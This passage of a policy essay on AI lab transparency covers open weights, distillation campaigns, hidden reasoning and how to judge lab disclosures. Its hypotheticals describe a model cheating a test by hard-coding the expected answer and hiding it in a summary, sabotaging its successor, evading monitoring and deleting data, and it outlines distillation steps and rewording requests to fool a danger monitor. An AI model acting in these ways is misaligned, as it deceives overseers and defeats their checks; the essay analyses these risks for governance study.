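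The two sides agree on more than the coverage suggested, since both see real benefits in open weights and accept that release is permanent. They disagree about whether to presume that release is safe or to require a test first. Amodei's argument is stronger for the most capable models, because the letter's general reasons why openness can help defenders can't show that a particular model is safe to publish.

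Both sides also have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, although Amodei denies that he wants protection from competitors. Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers that run open-weight models, and Nvidia sells the chips. Moonshot had a practical reason to publish Kimi K3's weights, since other companies could then run the model on their own machines. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after launch because it had run out of computing capacity.

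The White House did nearly the opposite of what Amodei proposed. On August 4 it showed labs a confidential framework for reviewing models before release, which asks them to submit only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). American open-weight models are exempt for now, though the government may include them if their abilities improve sharply. The exemption makes some sense while those models are well behind closed ones, but testing before release matters more for open-weight models because a lab can't withdraw them, as it can a closed model, if they turn out to be dangerous.

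### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score on a general index and finding when a public closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Other measures give longer lags, especially for hacking.

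| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4–7 months |

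AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released in most of 2025, so the gap in hacking seems to have narrowed. However, Epoch AI's later figure is at the top of AISI's range. The measured lag also depends on whether the test is public. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare for a test they have seen, so the shorter figures may understate how far open-weight models lag.

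Raschka cautions that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic's internal models have recently been about nine weeks ahead of its public ones. Adding that to Kimi's 93-day lag puts Kimi very roughly five months behind Anthropic's internal models.

A short lag weakens the case for withholding a model that is no better than those already available. If Heron is weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, a criminal who can't download Heron can download Kimi. Amazon's Ergo is a real example. Its weights came out on December 1, almost four weeks after those of Kimi, which scores higher. Ergo could still be better at a particular dangerous task, which an overall score would not show.

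For the strongest closed models, the same lag is a reason not to publish. If Anthropic released the weights of Fable 5.2, defenders would immediately lose the preparation time that AISI wants them to rely on. A few months is enough to fix a lot of software but far too little to develop and distribute a vaccine. If Amodei is right about biology, one careful lab can only postpone the danger, because another developer will soon publish a similar model. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

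The lag is also relevant to Bostrom's worry about pausing. On July 28, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research. With Moonshot about three months behind, American labs that stopped for six months might lose their lead. But Moonshot would be just as close if it kept its weights private, so banning their publication would not by itself make a pause easier.

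### What weights do not reveal

Outsiders with Heron's weights can study how the model behaves, but the weights don't show what data the lab trained it on, which safety tests the lab skipped, what its staff argued about before the release, or whether an earlier version had deleted a customer's database. Kapoor and colleagues add to this list the working conditions of the people who prepared the data, the energy used in training, and the harm the model has done since release.

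Publishing weights can make it harder to learn how people use a model. A closed lab holds conversation logs that an auditor could ask to see. When people run a model on their own computers, its developer has no such logs and may not know who the users are. In November 2026 the Trump administration was considering a rule that would make US companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The aim was to discourage companies from relying on those models, but the rule would also produce information that the developers lack.

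A lab can publish its weights and remain secretive about nearly everything else. The 2025 transparency index judged IBM, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba on models whose weights they had released. IBM came first, but the other three scored below average. The AI 2040 plan instead proposes keeping weights secret and research open.

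## Why do labs withhold research, outputs and reasoning, and are the reasons good?

Most leading labs withhold their weights, their research and much of what their models write, especially the raw chains of thought. Their usual reasons are to protect their commercial advantage, to avoid speeding up rivals or hostile states, to avoid helping attackers and, though they admit this less often, to avoid lawsuits and bad press.

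### Commercial advantage

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Suppose a lab spent $40 million testing twenty training methods, and only one worked. A rival that read the full account could skip the nineteen failures. If rivals could always do this, investors would have less reason to pay for such experiments, so some secrecy may benefit the public as well as the lab.

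Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, reply that technology companies made the same argument against openness in computer security. The field became more open anyway, and this does not seem to have crippled the industry. The reply is only partly convincing, because a company can publish its encryption method and still sell phones, but a lab's training methods may be much of what makes its model better than a competitor's.

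Still, labs use the commercial reason to withhold more than it justifies. It doesn't justify hiding information from a regulator or auditor who will keep it confidential. It hardly applies to facts such as how often Heron deceived its testers, which would not help anyone build a better model. Training methods also lose commercial value over time. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so keeping a two-year-old method secret probably protects very little, and labs could publish their methods after a delay.

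### Rivals and hostile states

A published method helps every lab that reads it, including those the publisher considers reckless or hostile. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that found the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14%, a ratio of roughly five to one. If American labs found a method that halved the computing a model needs, the ratio would in effect be more than ten to one while they kept the method to themselves, and would return to about five to one if they published it.

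There is some evidence that hostile armed forces would benefit from what labs publish. Just Security cites dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. The contracts show that a lab's models can end up in military use, but not how much an American lab's publications contributed.

Secrecy can also fail to keep information from its intended targets while still keeping it from everyone else. The Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from most of the US Congress but not from Soviet spies. A Chinese lab already working as fast as it can won't speed up much if it learns that an American lab has reached some milestone, but American lawmakers can't respond if they never learn of it. This is therefore a fairly good reason to withhold exact methods, but a much weaker reason to withhold general facts about how capable a lab's internal models are or how much the lab relies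 on them.

### When publication helps attackers

Publishing knowledge about a danger can help both those who would cause harm and those who would prevent it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain what determines which effect is larger. Suppose, for example, that Heron's researchers discover how to copy anyone's voice from three seconds of speech.

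Shevlane and Dafoe would start with what attackers gain. A paper would give little to a rich intelligence agency, which might discover the method without help, or to a petty thief, who couldn't understand the paper. Attackers in between, such as a fraud gang with one competent programmer, would gain the most because they could use the method but could not have invented it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Its limits depend on what the lab publishes. Publishing code extends it to people with less skill, and publishing weights extends it to people who can't afford to train a model.

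Then the researchers would ask what defenders gain. Banks might already know about the danger, in which case a warning adds nothing. Even if the paper alerts them, it only helps if a defence exists and people can adopt it at a reasonable cost. Defences vary a great deal between fields:

| What someone publishes | Possible defence | What it takes to spread the defence |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | A patch, often within weeks | An automatic update |
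| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Locks that have no master key | Someone has to replace every lock |
| How to make a dangerous virus | Sometimes a vaccine, sometimes nothing | Vaccinating the population |
| How to enrich uranium | Almost none | Shelters, which a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build |
| How to copy a voice | Checking identity in some other way | Millions of people have to stop trusting familiar voices |

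Publishing software flaws usually helps defenders, at least once the software's maker has had time to write a patch. AI misuse is often harder to counter because it exploits ordinary social habits. One such habit is recognising people by their voices, which is useful and can't be fixed with a patch. By 2020, criminals had already exploited it by using a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone.

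Automatic detection only partly protects against misuse. The makers of Grover, a fake-news generator, found that after they removed the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Detecting cloned voices might require phone companies to monitor everyone's calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only misuse, so research that makes misuse worse could still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

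They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, and say researchers should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. This conflicts with the marginal-risk test for model weights, which depends heavily on what people can already get elsewhere. Their approach makes sense for a regulator or an industry agreement, but a lab that follows it alone may give up the benefits of publishing without preventing any harm.

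In 2020 the main worry was fake text and speech. Much of the concern has since moved to hacking, where the target is software that can be patched. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, publication should do less harm there than with voice copying, if the patch arrives in time. The labs' handling of cryptographic weaknesses in 2026 fits this reasoning. Anthropic published the two attacks that affected no system in use, but it and OpenAI withheld their methods when the weaknesses were in cryptography that protects the internet. Such cryptography takes far longer to replace than a browser.

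### Why security engineers distrust hidden designs

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy steals its design. Its users keep only a short key secret, and they change it if the enemy learns it. Engineers call relying on a hidden design "security through obscurity."

Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a well-made system can make it harder to attack. Relying mainly on secrecy is risky, though, because it doesn't remove flaws, and an attacker may find them before the designers do. Many security companies therefore pay rewards for reports of flaws, and the US standards agency NIST chooses new ciphers through competitions that require a full public description of every candidate. Open code is only safer if people study it and the developer fixes the flaws they find.

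The lesson applies well to a lab's safeguards. If Heron's monitoring system works only while nobody knows which phrases trigger it, it is weak, and outside testers could have warned the lab, as METR's David Rein did at Anthropic. But Hall and colleagues note that many AI products' terms of service forbid or discourage such testing, and that some researchers have faced demands to redact their findings.

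The comparison with ciphers has other limits. A cipher's design is separate from the private messages it protects, but a model's training data shapes how it behaves, so letting outsiders inspect Heron's full design could mean showing them somebody's medical records. A measure can also stop working once it is published. If Heron's lab revealed exactly how it scores requests for danger, people could reword their requests until the score was low. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security, because reading the description of a sound cipher doesn't make the cipher less useful. Some researchers similarly worry that models may learn about safety tests from published work.

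Models can also be harder to repair than ordinary programs. An engineer can often find and rewrite the faulty line in a program, but nobody may be able to identify which part of a model causes it to lie. Kerckhoffs's principle is also about attack, so it offers little guidance on copying. A lab loses some of its lead when a competitor adopts its training method, whereas a cipher still protects its users just as well if a competitor uses it.

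Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against borrowing from computer security, while Hall and colleagues encourage it. But Shevlane and Dafoe are mostly concerned with new capabilities, such as a way to copy voices, and Hall and colleagues with how existing systems work, so that people can find their faults. A lab could withhold the voice-copying method and publish a description of its safeguards without contradicting itself.

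### Lawsuits and embarrassment

Disclosing training data carries the clearest legal risk. The writers who sued Meta in 2023 relied on the company's own list of sources. A dataset may also contain private or copyrighted material, and Hall and colleagues warn that publishing it can expose developers to serious legal and ethical risks.

That is a good reason not to repost the files, but it hardly justifies refusing to say what they were. If a lab infringed a novelist's copyright, she is entitled to ask a court for a remedy, but secrecy protects the lab from her claim by keeping her from learning about the infringement.

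Fear of embarrassment is an even weaker justification, though one version of it is reasonable. If every frank description of a fault ends up as evidence in a lawsuit, employees may stop writing faults down. Labs don't need to keep faults secret to avoid this, because a law can protect reports made in good faith or keep them confidential at first, as the American state laws do with incident reports.

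### How distillation works

Distillation gives labs a reason to guard even the ordinary outputs of their models. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry group, calls the model that produces the outputs the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. If a rival wanted to distil Heron's skill at repairing software, it might proceed as follows:

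1. It writes tens of thousands of tasks, each containing a faulty program.
2. It sends the tasks to Heron and saves the replies.
3. It runs the repaired programs and throws out the ones that still fail.
4. It trains its own model to produce the remaining replies, piece by piece, when given the same tasks.
5. It has the student attempt new tasks, asks Heron to grade the attempts, and rewards the student for good grades.

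CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often. The Frontier Model Forum says the result also depends on how many outputs the developer can collect and how much computing power it has for training.

Chains of thought are especially valuable for training a student model. Heron's final reply might be one corrected line. Its chain of thought would also show how it found the fault, which guesses it abandoned and how it checked the repair, so the student could learn the method as well as the answer. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests on coding and defensive security work, students trained on the exact reasoning outperformed students trained on high-level summaries.

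A large public archive of outputs would spare a distiller the second step. The distiller would need no accounts, pay no fees and face no bans, and every rival could use the same archive. Its value would depend on its contents. Millions of chats about recipes and holidays would teach a student model less about programming than a smaller set of well-chosen tasks. Long agent transcripts of difficult engineering work inside a lab would be much closer to what distillers want.

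### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The average of about 670 per account would not be unusual for a busy customer. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the labs had got access through resellers.

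| Lab | Exchanges | What the lab was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent skills, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |

DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produced chains of thought for training. Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model. Anthropic linked the accounts to the labs through network addresses and other technical data, and partners confirmed some of the links. Outsiders can't check most of this, because the evidence is in private account records.

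Other accusations were similar. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google reported attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described operators who had manipulated its models into reproducing their hidden reasoning. OpenAI blamed part of the campaign on people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) accused Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, of distilling the hacking abilities of leading US models.

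In July, TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta* reported that Moonshot had denied distilling American models. It also quoted the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatening sanctions over covert distillation on an industrial scale. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese lab on its trade blacklist for distillation.

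A common reply is that distillation is an ordinary technique. Labs distil their large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and OpenAI sells tools that help customers do it. In the July open letter, Microsoft and other companies describe distillation as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology, though they accept that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern. Anthropic also calls the technique legitimate. The dispute is therefore mostly about permission. Critics add that American labs trained their own models on text they scraped from the internet, often without permission. Just Security answers that the Chinese campaigns relied on fraudulent accounts, and that copyright owners can take American labs to court.

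Fraud is a good reason to condemn the campaigns, but it has no bearing on whether a lab should publish outputs. If Heron's lab put them online, rivals would learn just as much without needing false accounts. The decision to publish then depends on how much they would learn, which is hard to measure. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* points out that a developer may use another model's outputs at one stage of a long process, which obscures their effect on the final model.

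The labs' defences provide the best evidence that outputs help rivals, though it is thin. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that its new methods cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, O'Shei reports. Z.AI then missed its November target for its next flagship model. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said better safeguards against distillation were part of the cause. Outputs are not indispensable, however, since Z.AI released a smaller new model that same week.

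Both companies also defend secrecy about outputs on safety grounds. A model trained on another model's outputs can acquire its hacking skills without its safeguards, and the new model's developer may then publish the weights. This is a serious reason to protect reasoning about hacking or biology, but a weak reason to hide how Heron planned a delivery route, where the lab's interest is almost entirely commercial.

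### Hidden and summarised reasoning

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first major model trained to reason at length whose developer hid the reasoning. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a post from the Social Science Research Council, sets out OpenAI's reasons. The company wanted to check the raw chain of thought for misbehaviour, and a model trained to write only presentable thoughts might learn to leave the bad ones out. But an unfiltered chain could contain unsafe material, so OpenAI didn't want to show it to users. It also wanted to keep its lead over competitors and prevent distillation. ChatGPT users saw a summary of the reasoning, while API developers saw none of it, although they paid for the hidden text.

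In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which showed its full reasoning to everyone. Users liked being able to check how the model reached an answer, and this put pressure on American labs to be more open. But Anthropic, which had at first shown its models' reasoning in full, switched to summaries. Like OpenAI and Google, it now typically shows a short summary and the final answer.

OpenAI's argument about monitoring is a good reason not to train a model on how its reasoning looks, but a weaker reason to hide that reasoning from everyone. A lab could show the raw reasoning to researchers who expect it to be messy, as OpenAI did when METR investigated the Hugging Face attack.

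Suppose Heron has to make a program pass a test. It writes in its raw reasoning that a proper fix will take a long time, that it could just insert the expected answer, and that the user probably won't check. The summary reads: "Considered several approaches and updated the code so that the test passes." This is true, but a researcher who saw only the summary would miss the decision to cheat.

Researchers who see only summaries can't measure how often this sort of omission happens, because they can't compare the summaries with the full reasoning. They also can't test whether certain patterns of reasoning predict bad behaviour. O’Shei objects that customers may need the reasoning to notice that an agent has stopped following orders before it does something destructive.

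Defences against distillation can also hinder research. OpenAI's API now drops the later reasoning if a user edits an earlier message, and Zhou describes a similar restriction at Anthropic. This stops a distiller from manipulating the model into repeating its reasoning, but it also makes it harder for a researcher to change one detail of a conversation and see whether the same line of reasoning leads to a different conclusion.

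Evidence is mixed on whether a model's chain of thought matches the process that produced its answer. Models may also write out less of their reasoning. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reported that GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, which OpenAI said was unintentional. But outsiders need to read some chains of thought to judge how informative they are.

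Vetted researchers wouldn't need to read very many transcripts. METR's investigators worked from about 1,300, while the smallest distillation campaign that Anthropic described involved more than 150,000 exchanges. A transcript can be far longer than a single exchange, so the difference in the amount of text is smaller than the difference in those counts. Even so, a lab could let vetted researchers read raw reasoning on its premises while giving distillers almost nothing to train on.

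## Should disclosure be judged by its coherence instead of its quantity?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index counts what a lab discloses. A lab can score well on it and still mislead people, for instance by publishing a careful safety framework that its staff ignore. Disclosure can also be judged by its coherence. By this standard, a lab's disclosures should agree with one another, with what the lab does and with its reasons for withholding the rest, and outsiders should be able to check whether they do.

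Heron's lab could fall short in several ways:

- It contradicts itself. The system card says that Heron has never tried to avoid monitoring, while an incident report from the same month describes an attempt.
- It doesn't do what it says. The safety framework promises that a person will review every alert about Heron, but staff review one in ten.
- It applies a reason selectively. The lab withholds Heron's weights because no other company could keep them safe, then licenses them to its largest investor.
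- Nobody outside can check. The lab says it has "appropriate safeguards" and describes none of them.

Without the last condition, a lab that published nothing would pass easily, since it would never contradict itself. Under the full standard, a lab can still keep a lot private if its reasons are specific enough to examine and it acts as though it believes them. The case for this standard combines arguments from people who mostly wrote about other problems, including public trust and American missile defence, and who might not endorse all of it.

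### When more information doesn't help

The philosopher Onora O'Neill made an early case against judging disclosure by its volume in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. She observed that institutions had become more open without becoming more trusted. Openness ends secrecy, but people can still deceive in public, and large numbers of unsorted documents can make the deception harder to spot. O'Neill thought institutions should worry less about secrecy and more about deception, and should give people what they need to check particular claims.

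She later served on the working group behind the Royal Society's *Science as an Open Enterprise* (2012), which asked scientists for "intelligent openness", meaning that data should be accessible, intelligible, assessable and usable. Suppose Heron's lab published all 50,000 requests and replies behind its claim that Heron refuses 98% of dangerous requests. The data would be accessible if anyone could download it, and intelligible if the lab explained which requests it counted as dangerous. To assess it, readers would also need to know who wrote the test and whether Heron had been trained on similar questions. It would be usable if researchers could easily regrade the replies by a different rule. The lab could publish all 50,000 replies and still meet only the first of these four requirements.

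Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limits of transparency as an ideal in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), a paper on holding algorithms to account. An organisation can bury an important document among thousands of dull ones. People who look inside a system may not understand it, and the system may have changed by the time they do. Disclosure also achieves little if the people who receive it cannot act on it. If Heron's users learn that it often gives bad medical advice, they can switch to another model, but a patient whose hospital uses Heron may not have that choice.

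These are good arguments against treating volume as the goal, but they hardly justify publishing less. Nobody can write a clear account, or check someone else's, without the raw material. Volume is also less of an obstacle than it was in 2002, because a researcher can now ask an AI model to search a million pages, though this mostly helps people who already know what to look for.

### How secrecy can protect mistakes

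Secrecy can also keep a lab from finding its own mistakes. Kantrowitz (1989) made this argument about peacetime military technology in *The Weapon of Openness*. He distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to keep because their prestige, politics or money depends on them. In open science, critics can attack a cherished error in journals and at public meetings. In a secret project, the dispute usually becomes a political fight, and the side with more influence wins.

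Suppose Heron's chief scientist designed the lab's honesty test, and a junior researcher suspects that Heron can recognise it. If the lab has published the test, academics can look for the same problem, and she can cite their results. Otherwise, she has to persuade the chief scientist or somebody who depends on him.

Kantrowitz expected secrecy to do the most damage when a project attempts a large advance, because planners can't foresee the errors. Frontier AI research fits this description well. He also thought the damage grows as staff watch colleagues use secrecy to get ahead. A new organisation in an emergency can therefore keep secrets effectively for a while, as American scientists did in the Second World War. He accepted permanent secrecy about some things, such as the positions of submarines.

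Kantrowitz's remedy was to run open research alongside secret research and keep the two separate. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had objected to open research on cryptography. It feared, among other things, that a few academic mathematicians would show other countries that their own codes were weak. Kantrowitz replied that if a few academics could find what foreign secret agencies had missed, they might also find what the NSA had missed.

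The evidence for this argument is thin. *thoughts on the weapon of openness*, a sympathetic post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Kantrowitz gives few examples and cites even fewer sources. It also asks why private companies, which routinely develop products in secret, don't fail in the way he describes. His essay suggests a partial answer, since he was most doubtful about work that faces neither public scrutiny nor a free market. Customers soon complain if a company sells a bad phone, and they can complain about a lab's public models too. They can't do so for models that only the lab's staff use, so his argument should apply best to those.

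Greg, a commenter on the post, doubted that secret organisations inevitably decay. The NSA and many defence contractors have worked in secret for decades without obviously getting worse, and the NSA probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, an important way to attack ciphers, years before academics published it. If the drawbacks of secrecy stay roughly constant, its benefits may outweigh them. Greg preferred to share information in whatever way helps good actors most relative to bad ones, which sometimes means telling only some people.

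Greg's criticism seems right, but it doesn't refute the more modest claim that secrecy makes some errors harder to correct. The case for coherence depends only on that claim.

*Security Classification of Information*, a work on US government secrecy, describes how an official with inside knowledge can insist that outsiders would agree if they knew the same facts. Citizens, and even most members of Congress, then have to accept the official's judgement. A lab that says only that its unpublished evidence is reassuring puts the public in the same position. If the lab says what kind of evidence it has and why it can't publish it, people can at least check whether that reason is consistent with what the lab does.

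### Do models follow their published rules?

Some labs publish a model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave. OpenAI's spec says its models should never produce sexual content involving minors. Anthropic's, called Claude's Constitution, says Claude should avoid drastic, catastrophic or irreversible actions. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that these documents are useful only if people know whether the models follow them. Otherwise, parents might trust a model that ignores its rules about children, and a lab could respond to public complaints by changing the document but not the model.

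Chan, of the research organisation GovAI, found some of the evidence missing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3 Codex discusses whether the model destroys data, but includes no clear test of whether it pauses for approval when it should. In July 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) of xAI's chatbot Grok, and Grok began making frequent antisemitic comments. The risk framework xAI published the following month described no measures to prevent another such change.

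Chan proposes that labs do the following:

- report a test result in the system card for every behaviour in the spec, or explain why there isn't one
- keep publishing results after release, when people use the model in ways the lab didn't test
- describe serious violations, how the lab investigated them and what it changed, and collect these accounts in one place
- describe how the lab makes its models follow the spec, including who is responsible and whether staff can report serious violations

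Suppose Heron's spec says the model will ask before deleting a user's files, and the lab reports that it asked in 98% of tests, up from 95% for the previous model. Chan warns that such figures may not mean much. If customers' agents delete files a million times a week, a 98% rate still leaves 20,000 unapproved deletions. The tests may also have used short sessions, and a model's safeguards can weaken in very long ones. A low score might only show that a behaviour is hard to teach.

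A lab could also report the wrong figures, by mistake or to protect its reputation. Some other claims are easier to verify. Chan suggests that a lab's hardware could produce a digital signature showing that the system prompt in use matches the published one. Outsiders could then check this without learning anything else about the model, though the method might slow the system down.

Chan recognises a further weakness in the proposal. If people judge a lab by how well its models follow the spec, the lab has a reason to make the spec vaguer or drop the difficult parts, as with safety frameworks under SB 53. A spec also won't mention anything the lab is ashamed of. If Heron's lab had trained it to secretly favour the lab's owner, Heron could do so while following every published rule.

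Outsiders can also compare a lab's promises about itself with its conduct. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to accepting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access much like an employee's. Part of their job is to verify that the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Altman pledged that OpenAI would accept them too, and on November 16 it signed agreements with four assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements and thought they might well satisfy the White House Accord, but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He could check the agreements against the pledge from outside OpenAI because the pledge was specific.

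Anthropic's promises about pace are a more debatable case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed legislation to limit the pace of recursive self-improvement, in which labs use AI to build better AI. Labs would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help develop a more capable one. Anthropic promised to wait only 14 days, an offer that Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found absurdly small. It is small, but it doesn't contradict the proposal. Anthropic called it an experiment and a first step, and a lab that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, which it wouldn't under a law that bound them all.

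### Is a model too dangerous for the public too dangerous for its lab?

Patel would change Amodei's proposal so that a lab could not use a model to build its successor until the model had been available to the public for at least 90 days. He isn't asking labs to release every model, or to release any model before they have built safeguards. The public version could refuse to do advanced AI research, so that rivals couldn't use it for that.

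Patel's argument depends on applying a reason for secrecy to everything it covers. Some people at the labs say that their best models are too dangerous to release, because a determined user could trick one into helping with a biological weapon and the monitoring systems might miss it. Patel answers that if a lab's safeguards are that unreliable, it can't trust them inside its own data centre either. The model could sabotage its successor, and because the successor would be more capable, the lab would be taking a greater risk than the one it refused to take with the public.

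Patel goes further and says that the problems a lab must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor. His conclusion would follow easily if that were true, but public and internal use carry different risks.

One version of Heron might do whatever its user asks and have no aims of its own. The lab shouldn't release it, because one user in ten million might ask for help with a virus and get it. But the lab can reasonably use it internally, where a few hundred vetted researchers ask it to repair code, though the lab still has to worry about a malicious employee or a thief. Another version might refuse every dangerous request from users but quietly tamper with data when it helps train its successor. That version could spend 90 days in public without causing any trouble.

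AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, found Patel's essay very convincing overall but was less persuaded that a trouble-free public release shows that a model is safe to use for building its successor. Patel's concession weakens that inference further, because if the public version refuses to do advanced AI research, three months of public use will provide little evidence of how the model behaves when it does such research.

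Waiting might also mean acting too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Patel's argument works much better against some reasons for secrecy than others. If a lab withholds Heron because strangers might misuse it, the lab can consistently keep using Heron for its own research. If it withholds Heron because staff can't control it, the same reason counts against internal use, and the lab owes people an explanation. According to Mills, insiders gave both reasons in November, and some said that new models were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. "Too dangerous to release" could mean either, so a lab that uses the phrase should say which it means.

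The proposal would also let the public see more, whatever it showed about safety. Patel expects labs to release less as their models improve, because releases take effort that could go into research and because they may provoke governments. In a passage that AdamYedidia quotes, Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness. The firm estimated that Anthropic's own share of all Claude use had grown from less than 10% in the first half of 2026 to about a third. If that continues, customers will have less influence over what the company does.

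Patel's rule would place a considerable burden on labs. Anthropic's staff have recently used models about nine weeks ahead of the public ones. Under the rule, its researchers would have to work with models that had already been public for about 13 weeks. If release dates stayed the same, those models would be about five months behind the ones they use now. Labs would probably release models sooner to reduce the delay, which is partly what Patel wants, but the rule would also give them a reason to rush their safeguards.

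### A consistent account can still be false

The main objection to judging disclosure by coherence is that a lab can tell a consistent story that is false or leaves out the important parts. Heron's lab might run ten safety tests and publish accurate descriptions of only the eight that went well. If the lab kept its promises and never claimed to have published every test, an outsider would find no inconsistency.

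Anthropic's August risk report was a milder case, since the public version was consistent with the private one but sounded more certain. Publishing more pages doesn't solve the problem. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that although Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

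A lab can also be honest, consistent and wrong. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests somebody built. If the tests are bad, every document that relies on them will contain the same mistake, and the documents will still agree with one another. Models may also contribute to the mistake. One researcher told Mills that if labs keep making models smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

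A contradiction in a lab's disclosures is stronger evidence that the lab is hiding something than consistency is that it is honest. In a hypothetical group of 100 labs, 20 are hiding something serious. Outsiders who read only the published summaries find an unexplained contradiction at 10 of those 20, and also at 8 of the 80 honest labs, because honest people make mistakes. A lab picked at random has a 20% chance of hiding something serious. That chance rises to 56% (10 of 18) if outsiders found a contradiction, but falls only to 12% (10 of 82) if they didn't.

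Judging labs by coherence could also reward them for hiding inconsistencies. Research is full of results that don't fit together, and a lab that published its internal disagreements might look worse than one whose press office had removed them. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B is valuable largely because it shows engineers changing their minds. The standard therefore makes sense only if a lab can meet it by acknowledging a conflict and either explaining it or saying that nobody understands it yet.

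### How much of the record outsiders need

The invented numbers would change if outsiders could see more. Suppose they could read some of the underlying records, and found a contradiction at 18 of the 20 dishonest labs but still at only 8 of the honest ones. Then only 2 of the 74 labs without a contradiction, or less than 3%, would be hiding something. In practice, more records would also contain more innocent mistakes, so labs would need a chance to explain them.

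Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that labs haven't yet published enough for this sort of checking. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, is mainly concerned with the risk that people lose control of AI. She says that companies' claims about this risk are too general for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She therefore thinks outside investigators should spend less time verifying existing claims and more time producing new evidence.

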